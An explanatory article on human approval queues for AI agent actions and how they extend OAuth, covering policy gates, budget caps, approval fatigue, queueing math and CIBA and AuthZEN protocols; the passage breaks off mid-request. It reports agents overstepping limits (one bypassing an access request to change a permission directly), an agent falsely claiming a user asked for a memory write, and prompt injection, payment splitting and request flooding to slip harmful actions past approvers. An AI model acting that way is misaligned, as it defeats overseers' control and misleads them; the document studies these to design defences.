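# Human approval queues for AI agent actions and what they add to OAuth

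## What OAuth delegation decides and what it leaves open

In an AI agent, a language model chooses each step of a task and other programs carry it out, for example by sending an email or paying a bill. An approval queue holds steps the agent has proposed until a person decides whether they can run. Agents commonly access outside services through OAuth, a family of standards that lets users allow an application to act in their accounts without giving it their passwords.

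OAuth and approval queues are easy to confuse because both involve a person's approval. In OAuth, a person approves a program to perform a kind of operation, usually before work begins. In an approval queue, a person approves one operation, such as a single payment, just before the agent carries it out.

### From a model's text to a tool call

A language model produces text, which cannot make a payment by itself. To act, the model makes a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. The host (the program that runs the model) shows the model a set of tool definitions, the model emits a call, and the host executes it and returns the result, which can influence the next call. A call to a payment tool might contain a payee, an amount, a currency and an invoice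 number, and the model fills in all of them.

Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools. The study counted 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share of them take actions.

A payment through an agent can involve four parties: the user who set the task, the model that chose the payment, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. In an ordinary web shop, the customer who wants the purchase also presses the buy button. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the identity standards body OpenID Foundation, treats that button press as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent has to work out what the user meant, perhaps from a forwarded email thread or a scanned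 invoice, and it can get this wrong even when every credential is valid.

### How OAuth lets a program act for a user

Before OAuth, a user who wanted one service to fetch data from another gave the first service her password. According to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), that service had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed. The user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also locked out every other service she had given it to.

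OAuth gives an application its own credential instead of the user's password, and it defines four roles. The resource owner is the person or organization that can grant access, and the client is the application that requests it. The resource server hosts the account or data. The authorization server verifies the resource owner's identity, obtains the owner's approval and issues credentials to the client. In Hardt's example, a user lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, so the printing service never sees her password. South points out that an agent fits into this scheme as another client, and years of practice with web and mobile applications carry over to it.

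The credential is the access token, a string that represents a scope and a lifetime. The client sends the user to the authorization server, which should show her which application is requesting access, what access it wants and for how long. If she consents, the server issues the token, and the client attaches it to each request it sends to the resource server. The scope is a list of words separated by spaces, such as "email profile", and each authorization server defines what its words mean.

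The resource server must check on each request that the token is valid and unexpired and that its scope covers the requested resource. A bank may well add its own rules, such as a daily limit, but OAuth does not require them.

Token expiry gives only limited control over an agent. It limits how long a stolen token remains useful, but a one-hour token doesn't limit the number of payments an agent can make within that hour. The client may also hold a refresh token, a second credential that it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The new token cannot have a wider scope than the user originally granted, but the client can get it without a new decision from her.

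### Naming the agent as well as the user

A service may be unable to tell an agent's request from the user's. South reports that logs often don't distinguish between the two, which leaves investigators with little evidence. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues address this in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension to OAuth that lets a client trade one token for another. Under impersonation, the service that receives the new token can identify only the user, while under delegation the agent keeps its own identity and the service can tell that it is acting on the user's behalf.

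To obtain a delegation token, the client sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the user, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The new token can then identify the user in its "sub" field and the agent in its "act" field. If one agent passes work to another, the "act" fields nest, with the current actor outermost and the earlier ones inside as a history. A service that decides on access must consider only the current actor and the main contents of the token, not that history. Another field, "may_act", can identify in advance an agent that is entitled to act for the user.

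All of this helps anyone who later has to reconstruct a payment, but only if both names are there. Authorization servers don't have to issue such tokens, and McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's draft standard, that existing specifications still lack a consistent way to represent these relationships.

Even a token that names both the employee and the agent proves only that the agent is acting for the employee. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala argues that it is up to the organisation to decide whether the employee may delegate the job at all. The receiving system has to enforce that decision.

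### Why consent at the start cannot settle each later action

Vuppala's team ran into the difficulty while testing an assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was tomorrow. The agent skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. It took a shortcut to its goal, with no attacker or stolen credential involved, though this is a single anecdote from one team.

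Surapani and colleagues call the general problem the runtime enforcement gap, meaning the difference between the policies an organisation states at design time and the controls that operate when an agent calls a tool. A company can have a written policy that its agents must ask before they send money, but the policy has no effect on a payment unless some component intercepts the call and checks it. In one common pattern, which the reviewers call front-loaded authorization, someone approves a broad tool or a whole account before work begins. The reviewers rate this as weaker than ordinary OAuth consent because nobody knows at that point which calls will follow.

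A photo-printing service does much the same thing every time it runs, so a user can form a fair idea of what she is agreeing to. An agent, however, chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one, so when the user consents, it has not yet planned the later calls.

A second difficulty is that a scope specifies a kind of operation and little else. The scope "email.send" covers both a note to a colleague and a mailing to every customer. The scope "files.read" doesn't specify which documents the task requires or when the reading should stop. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, an extension for structured authorization details, gives a transfer of 45 euros to Merchant A as an example of a request that scope cannot adequately express. An authorization server could in theory define a separate scope for every payee and amount, but somebody would have to know the payees and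 amounts beforehand.

Judging each permitted operation separately doesn't help much either. An agent may be allowed to read a sensitive file and to send email, but doing one after the other could leak the file. The result of a call can also matter as much as the call itself. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an authorized order for a cloud machine returns one with administrator powers.

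A token can also remain valid after the task that justified it ends, or expire before the task is finished, and a call that made sense at the start may no longer make sense fifty steps later. South describes an agent that onboards a new employee over days or weeks, far longer than a token tied to a user's session will last. If the signing bonus exceeds the policy limit, the agent needs a standard way to reach the person who can approve the exception.

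*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* is a narrative review that relies partly on preprints, but the core of the argument for an enforcement gap hardly depends on that literature. Hardt's text shows what a scope is and which checks a resource server must make, and neither includes the purpose of a payment.

Better models will not close the gap by themselves. Surapani and colleagues grant that training reduces how often models propose unauthorized actions, and they count this as a useful first filter. But training does not guarantee that a model will avoid such actions, and it leaves no record of a policy decision that an auditor could inspect.

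South explains that asking the user before every call, the other obvious fix, makes the system less safe once there are so many prompts that the user begins to approve them by reflex. South calls this consent fatigue. For example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards whatever earns the most clicks, and within seconds the agent needs hundreds of calls to pause campaigns, adjust bids and move funds. A single user could have dozens of agents that make thousands of decisions a day.

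South concludes that fast agents need limits fixed in advance, such as a budget and a list of approved targets, instead of approval for each action. A person should be asked only about anomalous requests, for instance through a backchannel approval on a separate device. Under this approach, the queue covers only some of an agent's actions, and much depends on which ones.

### Allow, deny or hold

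A policy can allow a tool call, deny it and return a refusal to the agent, or hold it before execution until a decision is made. Surapani and colleagues call the third case step-up approval, which applies when an otherwise permitted action has an estimated risk high enough to require further approval. They would keep firm prohibitions separate from the risk estimate, so that a rule against sending personal data to an outside address without explicit approval applies whatever the risk score.

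The policy decision point decides whether to allow, deny or hold a tool call, and the enforcement point intercepts the call and carries out that decision. South traces this division to guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. It is useful in practice because a security team can change a payment threshold in one place without rewriting the agent. The model only proposes a tool call, which the policy decision point takes as input.

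Allowing or denying a call settles it immediately, but a held call has to be stored while it awaits a decision. The approval queue stores the call along with the name of the person who may decide and the deadline for the decision.

The enforcement point can be anywhere from a guard right beside the model to the service that finally executes the request. Surapani and colleagues find the same trade-off along the whole range. A component near the model has information about the task but little control over what actually runs, while one near the service enforces a strong boundary but often can identify only the credential holder. They recommend using several layers. In any arrangement, a queue protects only against actions that pass through an enforcement point, and South warns that agents that operate a web browser as a person would fall outside controls built for API calls.

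### An invoice for 4,800 euros

At a hypothetical company, an employee signs in at 12:00 and consents to a purchasing agent's access. The agent receives an access token that lets it make payments for one hour. At 12:05 it proposes to pay a supplier's invoice for 4,800 euros. Company policy holds payments above 1,000 euros until a manager has decided, so the enforcement point stops the call. At 14:30 the supplier sends a corrected invoice for 5,200 euros. The manager responds to the original request at 16:10.

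At 12:05 every OAuth check succeeds, so with OAuth alone the payment would go through. The token has 55 minutes left and its scope covers payments. If the company uses token exchange, the token also names the employee and the agent.

By 16:10 the token has been expired for three hours and ten minutes. If the manager says yes, a new token is easy to get through a refresh token or a fresh sign-in, but it carries the same general permission to make payments and would allow a payment of 4,800 euros, 5,200 euros or any other sum. A scope has no place to record which invoice the manager approved. The extension for structured authorization details could name the payee and the amount, but the agent's token in this example carries only a scope. The manager also took no part in the OAuth exchange, since the employee gave the consent at noon.

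An approval layer therefore has to add:

- selection of the calls that wait, so that a 40 euro order for printer paper does not sit in the manager's queue beside the invoice;
- a way to wait for hours, past the life of the token, and then take up the task again;
- evidence of the approver's identity and of the right to decide on this payment;
- exact coverage, so that a yes to 4,800 euros does not release 5,200;
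- a record of what the agent proposed, who decided, and what ran.

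## Choosing which actions wait for a person

The purchasing company's one-line rule holds payments above 1,000 euros. An agent also reads files, writes to suppliers, changes records and gains tools that whoever wrote the rule never considered, and a selection policy must cover all of these calls. Holding too few lets harmful actions run, while holding too many fills the queue with requests that the approver stops reading.

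### Deny, allow, then hold the rest

Selection starts when the enforcement point intercepts a tool call and passes it to the policy decision point. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a three-stage order. Deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions run without a prompt, and any action that neither set covers goes to a person.

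The order of the rules determines what happens when they overlap. Suppose the company allows email to known suppliers and forbids sending bank details outside the company. An email to a known supplier that contains bank details matches both rules, and it is blocked only because the deny rule comes first.

The default for calls that no approval rule covers matters just as much. Under Huang and Zhou's scheme, a missing rule means an extra prompt for the approver. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite default. Its procedure checks the user's role, the agent's list of permitted tools, the class of data and the remaining budget, among other things, and refuses the call at the first failure. A call that passes every check runs unless a rule requires a person's approval. The procedure therefore refuses a call to an unlisted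 tool, but it can let a listed tool pay an unfamiliar payee without approval if nobody has written a rule about payees.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes an experimental gateway between an agent and its tools that combines the two defaults. The gateway refuses a call that contains an unknown argument and holds every call to a tool whose arguments nobody has described in advance.

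The AWS guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds a tier between running an action automatically and holding it for approval. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run and trigger a notification to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. The middle tier keeps work moving, but the notification arrives too late to prevent the action, so this tier makes sense only where someone can still reverse it. AWS also recommends an automated filter before the queue so reviewers don't spend time on requests that plainly violate policy.

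### Which facts the policy can use

Huang and Zhou, like AWS, sort actions by whether anyone can undo them (reversibility) and how much damage they do if they are wrong (impact). The two don't always go together. A mistaken payment of 15 euros may be impossible to recover but still not worth a manager's attention, while a wrong price list is easy to correct but could cost a great deal in the hour before anyone notices.

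A tool call has no field for reversibility or impact, so the policy has to estimate them from the information available. The simplest policy separates actions that only read from those that change state. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform for scientific computing that logs users in through their home institutions and adds approval controls for actions that change state. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway also checks for amounts over a threshold, destructive operations and first-time recipients.

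The recipient check catches errors that an amount threshold misses. A forged invoice or a misread account number tends to produce a payee that the company has never paid, whatever the sum. First use of a tool is also a sensible trigger, because there is no record yet of what the agent does with it. Both triggers automatically stop applying with repetition, so the tenth payment to the same supplier no longer counts as new.

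How cautious the policy should be depends on the setting. Tripathi and colleagues define four security profiles. The lowest requires no approval by default, and the next requires it for destructive actions. The third extends it to writes and to actions with effects outside the company, and the strictest covers all regulated or external actions. Finer distinctions between actions reduce needless prompts but take work to maintain, and Huang and Zhou warn that a very detailed classification becomes a burden.

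Whether the user asked for an action is an unreliable basis for deciding if it needs approval, because that information usually comes from the agent. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' scenarios, the agent falsely claimed that a user had requested a write to its memory. The write went through under every approval design they compared, because the policy allowed such writes without a prompt. They advise against using the agent's own account of who asked to decide whether a person sees the action.

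### Why a limit on each payment needs a limit on the total

With an approval threshold of 1,000 euros, six payments of 900 euros, totaling 5,400 euros, go through without a prompt. This could happen without bad intent, for instance if a supplier bills per delivery. A second rule could hold any payment that would take the day's unapproved total above 2,000 euros. It would hold the third payment, which would bring the total to 2,700 euros.

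Kodathala and colleagues tested such a limit in simulation. A compromised agent that split a large payment into small ones succeeded in every trial without the limit and in none with it. Their default counts everything a user's agents do except reading, and it requires a new decision after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes. A standing grant, an approval that also covers later, similar actions, does not satisfy that requirement. The limit also needs a longer window, because 200 dollars every ten minutes adds up to 9,600 dollars in an eight-hour day.

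Kodathala and colleagues found that Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies a budget to the total spent only if the company that integrates the protocol stores past payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget both pass, even if their total exceeds it.

Budget caps can also fail when sub-agents work in parallel. Suppose an agent with 2,000 euros left starts three sub-agents and caps each at the remaining budget. No single cap exceeds the budget, but together the three could spend 6,000 euros. Tripathi and colleagues prevent this by having the parent agent reserve a share of its budget for each sub-agent. The shares plus whatever the parent keeps cannot exceed what it had. The reservation has to be a single indivisible step, or two sub-agents that start at the same time could both claim the same money.

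### Keeping the rule outside the agent

A rule such as "ask before paying more than 1,000 euros" is easiest to write in the agent's prompt. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) studied 21 production agent systems and found that five of 14 production policy layers depend on the model to follow written instructions. They consider this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

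An approval threshold of 1,000 written into a model's instructions is unreliable because the model reads the instructions and the invoice it is processing as text in the same context. The invoice can contain text that contradicts the instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The model may also overlook the threshold even without an attack. A separate program that compares the amount with 1,000 reaches the same result whatever other text the invoice contains.

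Moving the rule into code does not help much if the code runs inside the agent's own process. Kodathala and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the agent also controls its memory and its host. It follows from this assumption, though they did not measure it, that the attacker could answer an approval prompt running there. The remedy is to put the decision on a machine that the agent can only send requests to. AWS likewise tells its customers to enforce the tiers at a gateway, before the agent can execute anything.

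This puts the people who know the work best at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues observe that ordinary users write their rules in plain language, which gets the weakest enforcement, while reliable enforcement requires configuration files or code. A language model can translate these rules into that form, but its output still needs checking. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a rule system whose model-generated rules had a recall of 70.96%, so they missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints.

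A gate in the right place can still decide on wrong facts. Tripathi and colleagues separate the two ways in which an unsafe action gets through:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(wrong facts) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

Their proofs concern only the second term. If someone labels a destructive tool as harmless, the gate will apply its rules perfectly and still let the call run. They use the same distinction to interpret the remaining failures in their evaluation, where their system intervened on 94.8% of policy-violating events.

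### When one agent hands the action to another

The purchasing agent, which must ask a person before making large payments, might pass a supplier's invoice to a payments agent whose own policy has no such rule. If only the last agent's policy counted, the payment would no longer need approval. Tripathi and colleagues prove that in their system the approval requirement still applies after the handover.

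The proof is short. For each agent on the path, a flag H is 1 if that agent's policy requires approval for the action *a*, and 0 if it does not. The flag *h* for the whole path joins them with a logical "or", written ∨:

h = H₀(a) ∨ H₁(a) ∨ … ∨ Hₖ(a)

*h* is combined along the path with an "or", so it becomes 1 if any agent on the path requires approval, and no later agent can turn it back to 0. The procedure checks *h* before it releases the action and returns "approval required" if *h* is 1 and there is no evidence of approval.

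In the example, the purchasing agent's flag is 1 and the payments agent's is 0, so the path's flag is 1 and the payment waits. This works only if the system tracks the whole path and each policy correctly identifies the action. A rule about payments does not apply to a transfer that reaches the gate labelled as a generic web request.

Tripathi and colleagues also show that combining policies under the algebra never removes a requirement to ask for approval and never adds one that no policy contained. A team that adds its own rules can therefore lengthen the approver's queue but cannot shorten it.

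### What deployed systems ask

Wang and colleagues found runtime approval, in which an agent pauses while a user decides, in 15 of the 21 systems they studied. They used public documentation up to April 2026, so the count excludes mechanisms that companies did not disclose.

Most of the 15 ask about one command or call at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default about each shell command, as did the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf. Others ask about more work at once. Devin, another coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code changes, while GitHub's Copilot CLI can take one permission for a whole session. OpenAI's Codex runs operations without asking inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can access, and asks when an operation would go outside it.

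Products also differ in the choices they give the user. ChatGPT Actions, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, offer only allow or deny. The most common arrangement also lets the user make the answer last for the session or permanently. LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets the user edit the call before approving it, and Devin lets the user comment on its plans. Cursor's administrator settings have four outcomes: allow, warn, require a further approval step, and deny.

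This large-scale convergence is not enough to conclude, as Wang and colleagues do, that human participation is more reliable than automated judgment. Developers may also add prompts because they are easy to build and shift some responsibility to the user. Many of the systems are coding tools in which the person who set the task also approves the commands, which is different from a manager deciding on an employee's payment. Some agents now send approvals to a model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of Claude Code, citing an Anthropic announcement that auto mode is now the default.

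### How many requests one person can answer

Suppose a company's agents make 3,000 tool calls in an eight-hour day and its policy holds 5% of them for approval. If one person reviews all 150 requests at two minutes each, she spends five hours on them, or 62.5% of her day.

She has time to spare overall, but requests sometimes arrive while she is busy with another. The standard model of a queue with one server gives the average delay. Requests arrive at a rate λ of 150/480, or 0.3125 a minute, and she can decide them at a rate μ of 0.5 a minute. The mean time W from request to decision is

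W = 1/(μ − λ) = 1/(0.5 − 0.3125) ≈ 5.3 minutes

Two of those minutes are the decision itself and about 3.3 are waiting. As the load approaches what she can handle, the delay rises steeply:

| Requests in eight hours | Share of the approver's time | Mean time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 3.4 minutes |
| 150 | 62.5% | 5.3 minutes |
| 200 | 83% | 12 minutes |
| 225 | 94% | 32 minutes |
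| 300 | 125% | no stable average |

If the same company's policy holds 10% of calls instead of 5%, she gets 300 requests a day. She can decide 240 of them, which leaves about 60, or two hours of work, at the end of the day. If the load continues, the backlog grows without limit.

The model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, that decision times vary widely around their two-minute mean (following an exponential distribution), and that she takes requests in order and never leaves her desk. The averages are long-run figures, and a single day at 225 requests would probably not reach them. If every decision took exactly two minutes, the mean wait at 150 requests would fall by half, to about 1.7 minutes.

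With agents, the assumption most likely to fail is that requests arrive at random. Kodathala and colleagues found five agent frameworks in which a single turn of the model could create 20 pending approvals. At two minutes each, 20 requests take 40 minutes to review, so the last one waits 38 minutes before the reviewer opens it, even on a day when the average load is light.

Little's law needs much weaker assumptions. In any queue that is stable over time, the mean number of open requests equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time a request stays open. Here that is 0.3125 × 5.3, or about 1.7 requests. The law is useful because queue length is easy to observe. AWS recommends monitoring it, and a manager who finds an average of ten open requests at the same arrival rate can infer that requests take about 32 minutes to resolve on average.

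The company could hire a second approver or hold fewer calls. The approver could also decide faster. At one minute per request, she could handle 300 a day in the same 62.5% of her time, and the mean delay would drop to 2.7 minutes. Every measure of the queue would improve, but she would give each request half the attention.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, which South calls consent fatigue, is the habit of approving requests by reflex. Wang and colleagues write that users become "OK-button machines" when prompts keep interrupting their work. Their example is a developer who asks Claude Code to refactor an authentication module and gets dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and outside call.

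The available figures measure the number of prompts better than how carefully people read them. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that running commands in a sandbox cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%, which shows that a boundary can replace many approval requests. They also cite AutoPermissions, a research system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. This shows that people's answers are fairly predictable, but not how carefully they read the requests.

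Fatigue would show up as a fall in the catch rate, the share of harmful requests refused, as the prompts add up. A researcher can measure that only by knowing which requests were harmful. Even a very high acceptance rate would not prove fatigue, because a perfectly careful approver would accept 98 of 100 requests if 98 were harmless.

The common ways to reduce approval prompts have drawbacks. An "always allow" button permanently widens what the agent can do without asking, approving a whole plan hides the individual steps, and a sandbox's protection depends on how well it is configured. Wang and colleagues see the most promise in requesting approval based on an action's estimated risk. They cite RTBAS, a research system that stopped all targeted attacks in its tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. They found no production system that had adopted it, though they describe Codex's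 sandbox rule as an approximation.

Whether asking for approval less often makes a system safer depends on how quickly people tire. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to approve with each prompt during a session of ten tasks. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material an agent reads. In their central setting, the attack success rate was 0.62 when the approver was asked about nothing, 0.35 when asked about everything, and 0.31 when asked only about amounts and new payees.

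The selective policy performs slightly better, but its losses have a different cause. Of the 0.31, 0.25 came from actions that the policy allowed without a prompt, and only about 0.06 from actions that the approver saw and accepted. Better selection rules would therefore improve this policy more than a more alert approver would.

The fatigue model is an assumption, and no people took part. The ranking of the policies changes with the fatigue settings, so the gap between 0.35 and 0.31 is not evidence that selective prompting is safer in practice. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

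### Caps on pending requests

Selection rules are based on what an action does, but an agent can also overwhelm its approver by sending too many requests. A faulty agent might retry the same call repeatedly, and a compromised one might keep sending requests to get one approved carelessly. Kodathala and colleagues could measure whether request volume was limited in seven agent frameworks, and none of them capped or slowed pending approvals within a run. Microsoft's approval design, which they rate as the strongest outside design they tested, leaves such limits to the program that hosts it.

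Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and three per user across all sessions. It merges identical retries, limits each session to six calls a minute, and locks out an agent after three refusals. In simulation, an agent that flooded the approver with requests always got a harmful action approved when these limits were off, and still did 45% to 60% of the time when they were on.

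Limiting the number of requests still leaves much of the risk. Suppose an approver wrongly accepts a harmful request one time in five, independently each time. Over 20 harmful requests, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Over three, it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A cap of three removes most of the attempts but doesn't improve the approver's judgment of each one. To bring the risk over three requests below 5%, the approver could accept at most one harmful request in 59.

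Caps on pending requests also delay legitimate work. With at most three requests pending and two minutes for each decision, the approver never has more than about six minutes of work waiting. Any further actions wait on the agent's side, where a monitor of the queue's length does not count them. A purchasing agent with 20 legitimate invoices would need about 40 minutes of the manager's time with or without the cap, but with it, the agent could submit only three invoices at first and another each time the manager decided one.

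## Protocols for requesting approval and waiting for it

Once a policy holds a payment, the agent's software has to ask someone for a decision and get the answer, possibly hours later. A company can build this exchange itself, but then every agent platform needs its own connection to every approval system. Two OpenID Foundation specifications offer a common format. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) sends a prompt to a person's device and gives the client an access token if they approve. The newer AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile lets software request approval after a policy refuses an action and then check the policy again.

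### A prompt on another device

Ordinary OAuth sends the user's browser from the application to the authorization server and back. This doesn't work for a manager who is away from the application when it needs her consent. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a flow without the browser. It builds on OpenID Connect, a sign-in layer on top of OAuth. The application contacts the authorization server directly, and the server reaches the user on a separate device, often a smartphone. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper uses her phone to authorize a payment at a shop's terminal.

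In the invoice example, the client is the purchasing agent's backend. At 12:05 it authenticates itself to the server and sends a request like this one, shortened and without its web encoding:

```
POST /bc-authorize

scope=openid payments
login_hint=manager-17
binding_message=INV-2291
requested_expiry=28800
authorization_details=[{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "payee": "supplier-7",
  "invoice": "2291",
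  "amount": "4800.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
}]
```

The scope must include "openid". The client must supply exactly one hint identifying the person to ask, either a login hint or a token that identifies her. The last field comes from the Rich Authorization Requests extension.

The binding message is a short text meant to appear on both devices, so that a shopper can compare the code on the terminal with the one on her phone. This works less well when a manager is approving an agent's action, because she has no second screen to compare. If the message includes an invoice number, she can at least look that up.

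The server replies at once, before it has reached the manager:

```
{
  "auth_req_id": "1c266114…",
  "expires_in": 28800,
  "interval": 5
}
```

The client uses the "auth_req_id", a long random identifier, to check the outcome. The other two fields give the request's lifetime and the minimum wait between polls, both in seconds. The client proposed eight hours here, but the server may choose a shorter period. In the specification's example, the request expires after 120 seconds, which is too short for a manager who answers four hours and five minutes later.

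The server then authenticates the manager and asks for her decision. To prevent unwanted prompts, CIBA has an optional secret user code that she must give the client before it can contact her. The client is not allowed to store the code and should ask for it each time, which an unattended agent cannot do. Fernandez and colleagues recommend exempting some clients from the code, such as web applications that already have a secure session with the user. A company that exempts its agent needs another limit on prompts, such as a cap on pending requests.

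### Poll, ping and push

The client learns the outcome in one of three ways, which it chooses when it registers with the server.

In poll mode, the client repeatedly sends the identifier to the server's token endpoint. The server returns "authorization_pending" until the manager decides. If it is busy, it can return "slow_down", which requires the client to add at least five seconds to its polling interval. "access_denied" means that she refused, and "expired_token" means that the request timed out. At one poll every five seconds, the client would send about 2,940 requests between 12:05 and 16:10. The server can reduce this to about 490 by holding each request open until the manager decides or about 30 seconds pass.

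In ping mode, the server sends the identifier to an address the client registered, and the client collects the result from the token endpoint. The ping includes a secret the client created for this request, so the client can check that the ping is genuine. The server doesn't have to send a ping when a request expires, so the client must track the deadline itself.

In push mode, the server sends the tokens themselves to the registered address. The client doesn't have to authenticate to collect them, so it needs another way to check the delivery. The server includes the request identifier and a hash of the access token in a signed ID token, and the client checks that they match.

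If the manager agrees, the client in poll or ping mode receives something like this:

```
{
  "access_token": "G5kXH2wH…",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 120,
  "id_token": "eyJhbGci…"
}
```

The ID token is the server's signed statement about who authenticated. The request identifier stops working once the client has exchanged it for tokens. CIBA doesn't limit the access token to a single use, so the client can present it repeatedly until it expires, unless the bank allows only one payment per token.

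### Adding the payee and the amount

Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) defines an "authorization_details" parameter, which in the example states the supplier, invoice, amount and currency that the scope "payments" leaves out. The authorization server can show these details to the manager and attach them to the token, so the bank can refuse a payment that doesn't match them, such as one for 5,200 euros.

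Fernandez and colleagues allow extra parameters in a CIBA request, so the two standards can be used together. A technical profile by the Australian identity service ConnectID (2026) builds on both, and on the version of CIBA for financial services in the OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*. That version covers payments where the customer is not using a browser on her own device, such as at a fuel station.

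Adding payment details to a CIBA request can fail silently, because CIBA requires servers to ignore parameters they do not recognize. A server that does not support payment details could drop the payee and the amount, ask the manager to approve only the general scope, and issue a general token without returning an error. The client should therefore check which details the server granted. The bank must also compare those details with the payment it receives, or the details have no effect.

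### What a CIBA approval leaves unproven

The manager's approval produces a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. Fernandez and colleagues describe how a server can tie the token to the client's key, so a thief cannot use a stolen copy. Doing so protects the token but adds no evidence about what the manager saw.

The server signs the ID token, and the client can sign its original request, including the payee and the amount, but the person approving the payment does not sign its details. If she later denies agreeing to 4,800 euros, the company can show only what its backend requested and that the server recorded an approval.

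The party that wants the approval also supplies the details. If the agent misreads the supplier's account number, its backend can pass the wrong number to the authorization server, which has no invoice to compare it with. The manager would then see the payment as the backend sent it, with the wrong account number. The backend also chooses the approver through the login hint. CIBA requires the server to check that the hint belongs to a valid user, but the company's own rules determine whether that user may approve the employee's purchases.

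CIBA also fits poorly when someone other than the account's user has to approve. It is a way for a user to sign in and grant access, so when a manager approves a payment for an employee's task, the tokens identify the manager. The company has to decide whether the agent pays in the manager's name or in the employee's name, with the manager's token serving only as evidence.

CIBA may still become the usual way for agents to ask a person for approval. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, combines existing standards into recommended practices for agents instead of inventing a new protocol. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program with its own identity and short-lived credentials. According to API Evangelist's summary, also titled *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the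 draft uses CIBA when a human has to approve.

Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, because of the risk of prompt injection. In a CIBA exchange, the software around the model must therefore send the request and keep the token. An IETF working group on workload identity adopted their draft, and a successor called draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it by September 2026.

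### A refusal that someone can lift

To start a CIBA request, the client must already have identified the person to ask for approval. An enforcement point that has just stopped a payment may have only the policy's denial, with nothing to identify an approver. AuthZEN, an OpenID standard, defines how an enforcement point checks with a policy decision point whether a subject may perform an action on a resource, and the decision point returns yes or no.

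The *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) extends this exchange to refusals that an approval could reverse. McGuinness sums up the idea as "deny, but escalate" in the blog post *authorization denied is no longer enough*. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced the profile as an official working group draft on 15 June 2026, and its details may still change.

The enforcement point sends this query about the invoice. Messages from here on are shortened and show clock times instead of full timestamps.

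```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "user", "id": "employee-42"},
  "action":   {"name": "pay"},
  "resource": {"type": "invoice", "id": "2291",
    "properties": {"payee": "supplier-7",
                   "amount": "4800.00", "currency": "EUR"}}
}
```

The policy decision point answers:

```
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval_81",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
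      "template": "manager_approval",
      "expires_at": "12:15",
      "binding_token": "eyJhbGci…"
    }
  }
}
```

AuthZEN has no decision value for "hold", so it returns an ordinary "false" with an "access_request" object, which shows that approval can be requested. This is safe because an enforcement point that doesn't support the profile will block the payment. If the object is missing, the enforcement point must treat the refusal as final. The profile covers only missing authority, so if the payment failed because the agent left out the invoice number, the agent should supply the number rather than request approval.

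The 12:15 deadline is for submitting a request, not for the manager's answer. The refusal must also contain something that links a later request to it. This can be the "evaluation_id", which an approval service can look up if it has access to the decision point's records. An independent approval service can instead verify the "binding_token", normally a signed token from the decision point. Without either, a faulty or hostile enforcement point could ask the manager to approve an action that was never checked against policy.

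The signed form covers the whole subject, action and resource, including their properties, so it protects the 4,800 euros in the example. AuthZEN also allows a separate "context" object for circumstances such as the time of day, but McGuinness protects only the context fields that the decision point explicitly lists. If a developer puts the amount in an unlisted context field, a request for 5,200 euros would match the refusal for 4,800.

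### Submitting the request once

The enforcement point now sends the request to the approval service, which can be part of the policy decision point or a separate product:

```
POST /access/v1/requests
Idempotency-Key: 7b8d0f0d…

{
  "subject": …, "action": …, "resource": …,
  "client": {"actor": {"id": "purchasing-agent",
                       "type": "ai_agent"}},
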